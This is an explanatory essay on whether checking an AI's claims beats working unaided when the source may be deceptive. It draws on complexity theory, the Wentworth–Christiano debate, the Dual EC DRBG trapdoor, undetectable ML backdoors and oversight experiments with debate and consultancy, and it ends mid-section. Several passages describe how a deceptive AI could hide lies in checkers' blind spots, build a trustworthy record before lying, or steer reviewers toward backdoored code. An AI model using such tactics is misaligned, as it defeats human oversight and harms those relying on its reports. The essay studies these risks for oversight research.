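# Checking Claims from Deceptive Sources Compared with Finding the Truth Unaided

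## Checking a claim and working without one

People can answer a question by working it out themselves or by getting an answer from someone else and deciding whether to accept it. The second way can take much less work, because many answers are easier to check than to find. Much of the research on supervising advanced AI systems relies on this difference, since people may be able to check output they could not have produced. This advantage is less certain when the source wants to mislead. Recognizing a misleading answer can take longer than solving the original question, and a person who fails to recognize it may end up further from the truth than with no help.

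Suppose the organiser of a large conference wants to know whether her draft timetable has any clashes, such as one speaker due in two rooms at once. She can check it herself, or an AI system can tell her it has none and she can decide whether to believe it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use a case like this in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* to study how a person might check the claims of a large language model (LLM).

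The *source* is the person or AI system that produces a claim, and the *checker* is whoever must accept or reject it. (Computer scientists who study interactive proofs, in which one party questions another before accepting its claim, call them the prover and the verifier. Some AI researchers call the source a generator or proposer, and experimenters who study debates between AI systems call the checker a judge.) The *unaided baseline* is how accurately the checker would answer the same question without the source, and how much time and effort that would take. Working alone, the organiser might spend an afternoon reading and still have a fair chance of missing a clash. If she would have made fewer mistakes that way, she was better off without the source, even if her checking method catches nine lies in ten.

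*Deception* is output chosen to make the checker believe something false. A source can deceive by lying, by selecting true facts, or by leaving facts out. In an *honest error*, the source gets the answer wrong without meaning to mislead. Both can leave the organiser with the same false sentence ("there are no clashes"). But an honest source makes mistakes where it is weak, whether or not she is likely to look there, while a deceptive source that can guess where she will look has a reason to put the falsehood somewhere else. So if the items she checked were correct, that is decent evidence against honest error but much weaker evidence against deception.

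### Why checking usually costs less

Sudoku is the standard illustration of the difference between checking an answer and finding one, and Basu and Sabin (2026) also use it in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Solving a hard puzzle can mean trying and abandoning many partial solutions. To check a finished grid, a person confirms that it keeps the printed clues and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. This check doesn't depend on who filled in the grid or why, so it works even if that person is a liar.

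Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, makes the idea precise for questions with a yes-or-no answer. The class P holds the questions that an algorithm can decide in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP holds the questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that are quick to check. A *certificate* is extra information, supplied with a claim, that makes the claim cheap to check. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure V such that

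x is a "yes" case ⇔ there is some short w for which V(x, w) accepts,

where "short" means that the length of w is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of x. For "can this sudoku be completed?", x is the printed puzzle and w is the filled grid. The arrow runs in both directions, and for deception the important direction is from right to left: if the answer is really "no", then no w will make V accept, however clever the source that wrote it.

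The definition gives no such guarantee for "no" answers. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for a short round trip through a set of places. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anybody with the data could confirm the length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter tour existed took researchers another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. A dishonest source could therefore provide a valid certificate for a tour's length and let the checker assume that the tour is also the shortest.

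Researchers still don't know whether NP contains any problems that P does not, a question called the P versus NP problem. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the classes differ, which would mean that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP≠VNP, a related conjecture that does not settle P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as an algebraic analogue of P≠NP that researchers have regarded as a "warmup" since the late 1970s.

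Even a proof that P differs from NP would imply less about everyday checking than people sometimes assume. The conjecture concerns worst cases as inputs grow, and many particular sudokus are easy. It also covers only questions that come with certificates of the right kind. But where a certificate exists, checking it can take far less work than finding the answer unaided. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal version runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and members of the Lean community certified it within a day. The mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands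 the proof. The checkers still had to confirm that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement.

### The asymmetry in AI research

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, AI researcher Jason Wei uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the general pattern that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. But he notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and he thinks some tasks can take longer to check than to do, as when fact-checking an essay takes longer than writing it.

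Wei also points out that people can improve the asymmetry by doing some work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem at a glance, and with good test cases a programmer can check code without reading it. This is useful, but someone has to write the key first. The work per answer is trivial if a thousand students sit the same exam. But when the organiser has one timetable and one question about it, writing the key requires solving the problem, so that work belongs in the unaided baseline.

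His "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He breaks verifiability into five properties: an objective truth that everyone agrees on, speed, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a continuous score that ranks better and worse solutions. Because speed and noise are separate properties, a check can be fast and still track quality badly.

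In December 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that "evaluation is easier than generation" across many domains, probably including alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. If so, people could hand much of that research to AI systems and evaluate the results themselves. He cited NP (problems whose solutions can be checked quickly), sports (spectators can tell who is winning), smartphones and assessing employees. His most concrete evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more and reviewing it about twelve, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

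Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²), so 77% agreement is better than chance, but by less than it first appears. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, because the same convincing mistake can fool both. And most people who submit conference papers are presumably not trying to get a falsehood past the reviewers.

Leike acknowledged much of this. He listed exceptions, such as encryption and handwritten signatures (easier to write than to authenticate), and warned that inputs built by an adversary may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He thought they might still be easier to evaluate than to generate. When he presented the idea in a workshop talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), the audience challenged it almost at once. The transcript is partly inaudible, but he answered the first challenge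 by granting the cryptographic exceptions. He called a later point "exactly the right question" and postponed it, but little of that point is audible beyond a mention of adversarial studies. Towards the end he raised the worry himself, saying that an AI system would have an incentive to make proposals that look good to humans but contain fundamental flaws that humans would struggle to find.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong put the objection more bluntly in response to *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another statement of Leike's plan: "Evaluation is not actually easier than generation, when Goodhart is the main problem". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The commenter argued that selecting research that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. On this view, selection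 is enough to produce deception even if nobody intends it.

Leike's partial reply was that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to generate, human researchers could not convince each other either, and everyone would have to wait for everyone else to have the same idea. This is a fair point about research among colleagues, but it doesn't address the commenter's worry, because colleagues who mostly want to get things right can rely on each other in ways that a checker facing a deceptive source cannot.

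### Soundness and completeness

Complexity theorists who study interactive proofs use separate terms for how a checking procedure handles dishonest and honest sources. *Soundness* limits how often the procedure accepts a false claim, whatever the source does. *Completeness* guarantees that it usually accepts a true claim from an honest source. Zhang and colleagues quantify both by calling a review certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest LLM with probability at least 1 − γ.

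| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | The checker gains a right answer. Completeness makes this likely if the source is honest. | The checker throws away a right answer. |
| **Claim is false** | The checker believes something false. Soundness limits how often this happens. | The checker avoids the error, but may still have no answer. |

Either property is worthless alone. A checker who rejects everything has perfect soundness, and one who accepts everything has perfect completeness.

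A sound checking procedure can save almost no work, as the timetable example shows. Suppose a clash-free timetable has to meet J separate requirements. If the organiser picks one at random and checks it against fixed records, a faulty timetable fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the LLM outputs. But if J is 200 and there is a single clash, one check finds it only 0.5% of the time. To find it with 95% probability, she has to check 190 different requirements, which is nearly all the work she would have done alone.

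More checks also raise the risk of rejecting a true claim, because human checkers make mistakes and even an honest LLM sometimes gives an inadequate answer to a fair question. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound on completeness by multiplying, over all the rounds, the chance that the LLM answers adequately and the human checks correctly. If the LLM never fails and the organiser carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, then over 190 checks a correct timetable is guaranteed only about a 15% chance of being accepted. The actual chance may be higher if some of her mistakes are harmless.

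### Cost, accuracy and damage

"Checking is easier" can mean that it takes less effort, gives more right answers, or leaves the checker safer. One of these can be true without the others.

A checker who rejects a claim usually has to go back to the original question. Suppose solving it alone takes time *s*, checking a claim takes time *c*, and the checker rejects a share *r* of claims and then solves those questions alone. The average time with the source is then *c* + *rs*, which is less than *s* only when *c* is less than (1 − *r*)*s*. If solving takes an hour and checking takes fifteen minutes, the source saves time only while the checker rejects fewer than three claims in four. Above that rate, she would do better to ignore the source, even if her checks are never wrong.

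People's accuracy when checking claims has to be compared with their accuracy on the same questions when working alone. A quick check that lets through one false claim in five may help someone who would otherwise be guessing, but an expert may do better without it.

The damage errors cause depends on which ones get through, as well as how many. An engineer vetting a hundred software updates alone might wrongly approve ten, all with ordinary bugs. With an AI system's advice, she might wrongly approve only four, but they would be ones the system steered her towards because each contains a hidden way into the company's network. She would be much worse off, even though the advice saved her time and raised her accuracy. When errors are honest, it is often reasonable to estimate the damage by multiplying the error rate by an average loss. This does not work with a deceptive source, because it can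 save its lies for when they matter most.

### The judge alone, consultancy and debate

Experiments on AI oversight make these comparisons measurable. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setup, in which a judge has to choose between two candidate answers to each question, one of them correct.

In the baseline condition, the judge answers without help. In *consultancy*, which Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, one AI system or human expert argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions before deciding. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who is weaker than they are in the cases of most interest.

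Assigned consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. This makes the condition a harsh test of a single adviser. Kenton and colleagues intend it as a worst case and say it is probably a weak baseline for debate to beat. They also run an "open" version, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. A consultant assigned the wrong answer is playing a deceiver on instruction, whereas the wrong answers in open consultancy are closer to honest error.

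A judge working "alone" may also have the source material or lack it. In part of their work, Kenton and colleagues let the consultants and debaters read an article that the judge cannot see, and they test the unaided judge both with the article and without it. The judge without the article is the fair comparison if the checker could never have obtained it, but if she could have read it in the time she spent listening to arguments, the fair comparison is the judge with the article, who is much harder to beat.

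In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measure the starting point differently, without a separate unaided group. Each judge picks an answer and rates their confidence from 0 to 100, then reads the debate and answers again, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction. They also balance the judges so that about half begin with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. The first answers therefore reflect that balancing as well as what people know. Judges also give these answers quickly, and someone with half an hour and a library might do considerably better alone.

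## Why a finished object can be harder to check than to make

The judges in these experiments choose between two answers. Often, though, a source hands over something it has made, such as a program, a design or a trained AI model, and the checker has to decide whether that object has a property she cares about. Even if the source found it easy to make an object with that property, it may be hard for anyone else to tell that the object has it.

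### Programs that halt

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who think checking is easy are generalizing from problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check by definition. Their belief then amounts to saying that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy, which he considers a much less impressive claim.

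His counterexample concerns programs that eventually stop running, or halt. Writing one is trivial, since a program can just print "hello" and stop. But no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts. The proof goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a checking program H always gave the right answer. An adversary could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "never halts", D stops. Either way H is wrong about D, so H can't exist.

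The adversary in this proof designs D around the checker, H. H might be right about nearly every program that people write, but someone who knows how H works can construct one that it gets wrong. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that the same probably holds for any quick check, because it should be easy to produce halting programs that the check fails to confirm. For example, someone who runs each program for an hour and accepts those that stop can't confirm one that stops after two hours.

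Wentworth treats this adversary as the main reason checking can be harder. The maker needs only one program that halts and can pick the simplest, while the checker needs a method that works on every program she might receive. An adversary will send her the programs on which her method fails, so she can't accept a few strange exceptions as she could if programs arrived at random.

Several commenters reasonably objected that a real checker has to check only one program, not all possible programs. For any single program the right answer is either "yes" or "no", and a trivial program could print it, although the checker may not know which answer is right. Turing's result therefore doesn't prove that any particular program is hard to check. The weaker point that carries over to ordinary checking is that a source who picks the object can pick one that the checker's method handles badly.

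### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied in the comments. He thinks most people's intuition that checking is easier than making comes from everyday experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

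In his view, the halting example shows only that making an object can be easier than judging a borderline case. He can meet a request for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall by making one of 12 inches. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and an agreed meaning of "tall", but he could ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if he asked for a program that halts, he might receive one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. That program halts only if the axioms are inconsistent, so he would reply "try again".

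Sending back objects that confuse the checker is a good way to deal with them, but Wentworth answered that a deceptive source can instead look for objects that fool both the checking procedure and the checker. The checker would have no reason to send those back. In the sand example, the pile would measure a clear 12 inches and have an upturned bucket inside.

Wentworth also thinks the everyday examples are a biased sample, because people tend to outsource work whose quality they can see. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. If missing a problem carried a death sentence, he says, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano replied that if including an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thinks delegating work to AI requires only that fraud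 have a "meaningful probability of being caught".

Whether that is enough depends on what the source has to lose. A fraudster who gains $100,000 if he succeeds and pays $1 million if he is caught will lose money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds one in eleven. A weak check is a good deterrent in this case, but it does much less against a source that has to succeed only once or doesn't mind the penalty.

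Christiano accepted that defenders are at a disadvantage in one respect, because an attacker can hide an attack in a single place while the defender has to spread her effort over the whole program. But he pointed out that a flaw is usually easy for her to confirm once somebody has shown it to her. In his talk, Leike makes the same point about bugs. Christiano asked for a counterexample, a real vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has explained it.

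Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases if they existed, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at jury trials and at the obfuscated C contest, in which programmers compete to write unreadable code. He considers jury trials so unreliable that jurors must sometimes be unable to confirm a flaw that a lawyer has pointed out. Another commenter found the jury evidence unconvincing, because jurors may also misunderstand or ignore the official criteria.

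Christiano thought people could still look for evidence. They could search for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and see whether anyone can construct such flaws on purpose. In software, they could also settle an argument about a vulnerability by carrying out the attack. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

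A famous mistake in mathematics supports both men. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method fails. Checking Heawood's example was much easier than finding it, as Christiano would expect. But nobody found it for eleven years, although Kempe wasn't trying to hide anything.

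Christiano seems right that most known flaws are easy to confirm, and Wentworth seems right that this helps little until somebody finds them. Christiano expects AI systems to find many of the flaws. One commenter asked what happens when programmers fix each problem an AI reports and ask it to look again, until it eventually reports that the code is fine. That report is a claim about the entire program, so the checker can't confirm it by looking at a single line.

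### Why the checker can't always ignore the claim

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argued in the comments that checking an answer can never be harder than finding it, provided that the checker may use any valid method. In ordinary terms the argument runs as follows:

1. There is a fixed question, such as whether a particular timetable has a clash, and the checker may use any method that always gives the right answer.
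2. Someone working alone can answer the question with some procedure A, at a cost of T.
3. The checker can run A as well, and nothing obliges her to read what the source sent.
4. She can therefore ignore the claim, run A, and accept the claim only if A gives the same answer.
5. This check is always right and costs T, so the cheapest reliable check costs at most T.

In Kosoy's formal version, the source's "proof" is an empty string, and checking it means running A. She notes that this proves only the trivial fact that every problem in P is also in NP, not the harder claim that the two classes differ.

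The argument holds when the checker has one question and can choose how to answer it. A source that lies about the timetable can't make the organiser do worse than she would unaided if she ignores it from the start. If she examines the claim first, she loses the time that takes, and she may lose more if the claim influences her.

The argument fails in Wentworth's example for two reasons. First, no procedure A can decide, for every program, whether it halts, so premise 2 is false in general. Second, the meaning of "finding" changes. For Kosoy it means answering whether a particular timetable has a clash, while for Wentworth it means producing any object with the right property. An organiser who can draw up a clash-free timetable of her own doesn't learn from doing so whether the one on her desk has a clash.

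If she can replace that timetable with her own, a version of Kosoy's argument works again, since getting *some* good timetable never has to take her more work than making one. But sometimes she has to accept or reject the object in front of her, perhaps because she can't make a substitute or the object is already in use. An inspector who visits another country's reactor has to judge that reactor, and being able to build a safe one at home wouldn't help her much.

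### Recognising a product of two primes

One commenter proposed semiprimes as a cleaner example than halting. A *semiprime* is the product of two prime numbers, such as 13 × 17 = 221. Making one takes a single multiplication. To recognise 221 as a semiprime without help, a checker can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Only the last division has no remainder, and it gives 17, which is prime.

This takes only six divisions because 221 is small. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers the product of two primes with 1,000 digits each. Finding the primes from the product is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second. Fast tests can show that the product isn't prime, but nobody has published a fast way to count its prime factors without finding them. A dishonest source could multiply three primes of about 667 digits instead, and the checker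 would have no practical way to tell the difference.

If the source also supplies the two factors, checking is easy again. The checker multiplies them and uses a fast test to confirm that each is prime. The factors are a certificate, so she doesn't have to trust the source. An honest source can supply them with almost no extra work because it needed them to make the number.

Making the object in this example was easy because the maker started with information that the finished object doesn't reveal. Another commenter described the general case, in which making an object involves N random bits (zeros or ones). Someone who knows the recipe but not the bits may have to try up to 2^N possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 128 bits.

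The maker can't always share that information. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, part of each public key is a semiprime, and the owner has to keep its factors secret because anyone who has them can read messages encrypted with that key. Cryptographers have devised ways to prove that such a number has the right form without revealing the factors, but these also require the owner to cooperate.

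### Constants that may have a trapdoor

Some properties leave no trace in the object. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys, and in 2006 the US standards institute NIST published Dual EC DRBG, a method for generating them. The standard includes two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Adding two such points gives another point on the curve, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. The multiplication is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the result.

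The generator keeps a secret number s. It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the point sQ, and the horizontal coordinate of sP becomes the next secret number. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that this design allows for a trapdoor. Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. From the output they can reconstruct sQ, after trying about 65,000 possibilities for the part that the generator leaves out. They then multiply by d:

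d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

This gives them the next secret number, and with it everything the generator will output afterwards.

Someone can easily pick P and Q with a trapdoor by choosing d first, and can just as easily pick them at random without learning d. The results look the same, and a suitable d exists for every pair of points the standard could have used. The checker wants to know whether another party knows d, but P and Q contain no information about this. Even if she managed to calculate d, she would only show that she knows it herself.

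Shumow and Ferguson didn't accuse anyone of planting a trapdoor. In September 2013 newspapers reported on leaked documents about the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had promoted the design, and NIST then advised people to stop using the generator. There is still no direct public proof that the NSA knows d. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, disclosed that its firewall software contained unauthorised code. Outside researchers found that one of the changes had replaced Q with a different point. Customers had been running altered versions since 2012, and the new point worked as well for them as the original.

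The practical solution was for users to generate their own points instead of relying on other people's constants. This takes a computer very little time, and an appendix to the standard explained how to do it. A source can also derive the constants from a public phrase by a fixed scrambling procedure, which makes it hard to choose d first. The checker then has evidence of how the source made the constants, which she could not have got from the constants alone.

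### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A trained AI model is similarly hard to check if whoever trained it may have planted a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that they can trigger later. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which the US tax authority buys a model from a company called Eve to decide which tax returns look fraudulent. The model classifies 90% of ordinary returns correctly. But Eve sells tax evaders tiny changes, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", that make the model pass a fraudulent return. The tax authority could test the model on thousands of ordinary returns and never come across one of these changes.

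In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir prove that some backdoors are impossible to detect efficiently. They consider every test D that runs in polynomial time. D receives either a clean model or a backdoored one and has to guess which. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such D,

|Pr[D says "backdoored" for a clean model] − Pr[D says "backdoored" for a backdoored model]| ≤ ε(n),

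where n measures the strength of the cryptography and ε(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of n. In other words, the best efficient test does almost no better than guessing. They prove this for two kinds of access:

| What the checker has | Which models the result covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| She can submit inputs and read the outputs | Any model | Secure digital signatures exist, so that only the holder of a secret key can sign a message |
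| She also has the model's complete description and its training data | Models from particular algorithms that learn over random features, which put the data through random transformations first | Certain mathematical problems are hard, such as one called continuous learning with errors |

A checker who can see only inputs and outputs can't efficiently find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models disagree. If she has full access, the result holds even when the attacker must use a prescribed training algorithm on prescribed data and controls only the random numbers.

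The paper's conclusion that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than its theorems. The result for full access doesn't cover the large neural networks behind today's chatbots, and the result for any model leaves open the possibility that someone could find the backdoor by examining the model's internals. Many real backdoors may also be much cruder than the ones in the paper. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a general method for certifying any classifier as clean by testing it. A tax authority could avoid the risk of a backdoor from Eve by training its own model with its own random numbers and data it trusted.

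### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In 2024, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues proposed that a checker may be able to get around this by removing a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a program P that should add and subtract numbers modulo n (wrapping round at n, as hours do on a clock) but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to calculate x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each of the three answers has about an 85% chance of being right, so all three are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the majority answer is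 right about 99% of the time. This works even if P gives the wrong answer when given x + y directly, and the user never learns where the errors are.

A real attacker would concentrate the model's errors, and can corrupt its answers everywhere around a chosen point without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. Randomised smoothing, an existing defence against small malicious changes to an input, can therefore fail, because it asks the model about many points close to the one of interest. Goldwasser and colleagues instead ask about random points that each look like an ordinary input, chosen so that the answers can be combined into an answer for the original point. Since the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, most of these answers are good wherever the attacker has hidden the backdoor.

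They assume that the true answers to the task follow certain mathematical patterns, and they assume nothing about the model that the checker can't verify directly. They prove results for answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. They guarantee that the cleaned output will be accurate on average, though not necessarily right for each input, and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

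The method also has to use fewer resources than training a new model from scratch, since otherwise the checker could ignore Eve's model and train her own. In the cases they cover, Goldwasser and colleagues get some value from a model that nobody can certify. They call the results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. People use language models for tasks such as writing and programming, where nobody has shown that the right answers follow patterns this simple.

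The result also depends on what the attacker controls. In 2024, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied a related game in which the attacker chooses the task but the input is random. In the model of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker chooses the input but not the task. Christiano and his co-authors also found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

### Accepting only what is easy to check

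A checker can also refuse anything that isn't in an easily checked form. Christiano recommended this for programs. If he wanted a program that halts, he would write one that obviously does and send back anything less obvious. Another commenter suggested accepting a program only if it contains no loops and no recursion (parts that call themselves). Such a program always halts, and it is easy to check for loops and recursion.

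This is consistent with Turing's result because the checker no longer tries to decide whether every program halts. She accepts a limited set that she knows to be safe and rejects the rest, including many that do halt. In the language of interactive proofs, she keeps soundness and gives up some completeness. An honest source can often adapt by rewriting its program or attaching a proof that a proof checker can confirm. But most useful programs contain loops, so a rule this strict would exclude them.

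Websites already do something similar. A commenter pointed out that most of them don't let users post plain HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. They offer a restricted format such as Markdown instead. Site owners do let some employees write HTML, and rely on code review and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. The commenter suspected code review works only because reviewers assume good intent.

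The rule protects the checker only from the dangers it covers. A restricted format can keep harmful code off a web page, but the text can still contain lies. Wentworth returned to this problem in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he describes looking at the ordinary goods in his house. In the comments, he gives the example of a desk and chair that seem fine but hold his neck at a bad angle. He notices the pain only hours later and has to work out the cause. He argues that the easily checked features of a chair usually don't include everything that matters to the buyer.

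One commenter replied that he didn't much care whether his refrigerator or keyboard had hidden flaws, unless making a better one would be easier than noticing them. This seems right for household goods, because most buyers couldn't make a better refrigerator and its manufacturer has little reason to harm them. His argument is less reassuring if the maker may have added the flaws deliberately, because the buyer then can't use her experience with other refrigerators to judge how bad they are likely to be.

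## What a claim is worth when the source's intent is unknown

A checker who can't inspect an object well enough herself may have to rely on what the source tells her about it. The weight she should give the claim depends on how likely the source is to be deceptive, and for a yes-or-no question she can calculate that weight.

Suppose an honest source gives the right answer 95% of the time. A deceptive source knows just as much but gives the opposite answer, so it is right only 5% of the time. If the chance that the source is deceptive is *d*, a checker who always accepts its answer is right with probability

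0.95(1 − d) + 0.05d = 0.95 − 0.9d.

Every ten-percentage-point increase in suspicion lowers her accuracy by nine points. At d = 0.5 the claim is worthless to her because she is right half the time, no better than chance, even though the source knows the answer to nearly every question.

Usually she should stop following it well before that. If she is right 70% of the time alone, the source stops helping when 0.95 − 0.9d falls to 0.7, which happens at a d of about 0.28. The better she is at the task, the less suspicion it takes:

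| Checker's accuracy alone | The source helps only if d is below |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.44 |
| 70% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.06 |

The same source can therefore be worth following on one kind of question and not on another. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. In that model, a user can rationally hand every decision to an AI only if its values match the user's almost perfectly, but can hand over particular kinds of decision despite a moderate mismatch if the AI is sufficiently more knowledgeable or capable than the user.

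Combining the claim with her own opinion doesn't help the checker if both are plain yes-or-no answers, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and the errors in the two are independent. Her best policy is then to go with whichever is more likely to be right. She gains from combining them only if she can tell which questions she is unsure about and follows the source on those. When d is above about 0.72, the source is right less than 30% of the time, so in theory she should believe the opposite of what it claims. But a deceptive source that expected this would switch to telling the truth. The 5% figure assumes that the source expects her to believe it.

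### Why a good record doesn't settle the matter

The obvious way to estimate d is to look at the source's past accuracy. Suppose the checker starts with d = 0.2. If a deceptive source lied about everything, one correct answer would lower d to about 0.013, and a second would lower it below 0.001.

A source that wants her to believe an important lie later has no reason to behave like this. It will answer the easily checked questions as accurately as an honest source would. Both kinds of source are then right 95% of the time on those questions, so correct answers don't help her tell the two apart, and d is still 0.2 after a hundred correct answers.

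The economist Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). When people can't observe someone's motives, he becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and at some point he may benefit from exploiting that reputation by lying. An enemy has as much reason as a friend to build such a reputation. A long record also makes the eventual lie more valuable to him, because people risk more on the word of someone who has never misled them.

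For example, a bookkeeper might report on 100 payments, of which 99 are for $1,000 each and one is for $1 million. If he lies only about the large one, he is right about 99% of the payments but wrong about 91% of the money.

Reputation is still useful. An enemy gives the checker accurate answers while building one, and may never lie if it can always gain more by waiting. A track record is also better evidence if the source couldn't tell which answers she would check, and if the checked answers mattered as much as the ones she relies on now.

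### Random errors and chosen errors

People usually compensate for imperfect checks by using several. If three independent checks each catch 80% of errors, an error has a 0.8% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of passing all three, which is excellent protection against honest mistakes.

How well combining checks works against a deceptive source depends on why the checks miss errors. Suppose the object has 1,000 places where an error could be, and each of three checks always overlooks its own fixed set of 200. If those sets overlap only by chance, about eight places escape all three checks. A random error lands in one of the eight 0.8% of the time, but a source that knows where they are can put every error there, and all of them will get through. In practice, the checks may miss many more places in common, since they often rely on the same records or assumptions.

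If each check instead picks a new random 800 places, the source has no blind spot to aim at, and its chance of getting an error through is 0.8% wherever it puts the error. The average catch rate is the same in both cases, so the checker can't learn which case she is in by measuring that rate on ordinary mistakes.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a false report that passes the only check available. A doctor knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients, but not which ones. She gives an AI access to an attribute that 60% of patients have and asks how it relates to the treatment. Suppose the patients who lack the attribute are exactly the ones who would benefit. A deceptive AI reports that none of them would, and that two-thirds of the patients with the attribute would. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the success rate she knows. She treats the patients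 with the attribute, and none of them benefits.

Fudenberg and Liang score a correct treatment as 1, a wrong treatment as −1 and no treatment as 0. Without the AI, the doctor would treat nobody, because most patients wouldn't benefit, and would score 0. An honest AI raises her average to 0.4 per patient, while a deceptive one lowers it to −0.6. If d is the probability that the AI is deceptive, the expected gain equals the expected loss when 0.4(1 − d) = 0.6d, so in this example she should ignore the AI if d is above 0.4.

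Their solution is to limit how many patients a lie can affect. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI knows only an attribute that separates 1% of them from the other 99%. Whatever the AI reports, at most about a quarter of the large group can need treatment, so the doctor will never treat that group. A lie can therefore harm at most 1% of patients, though this also limits an honest AI to helping 1%. The protection is weaker when half of all patients need treatment, because the AI can report that slightly more than half of the large group needs it, and the doctor will treat the whole group.

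### Talk that costs nothing

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much people can learn from someone whose interests differ from theirs. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this theory into two traditions. In one, speakers can withhold information but can't lie. In the other, called *cheap talk*, they can say anything without penalty.

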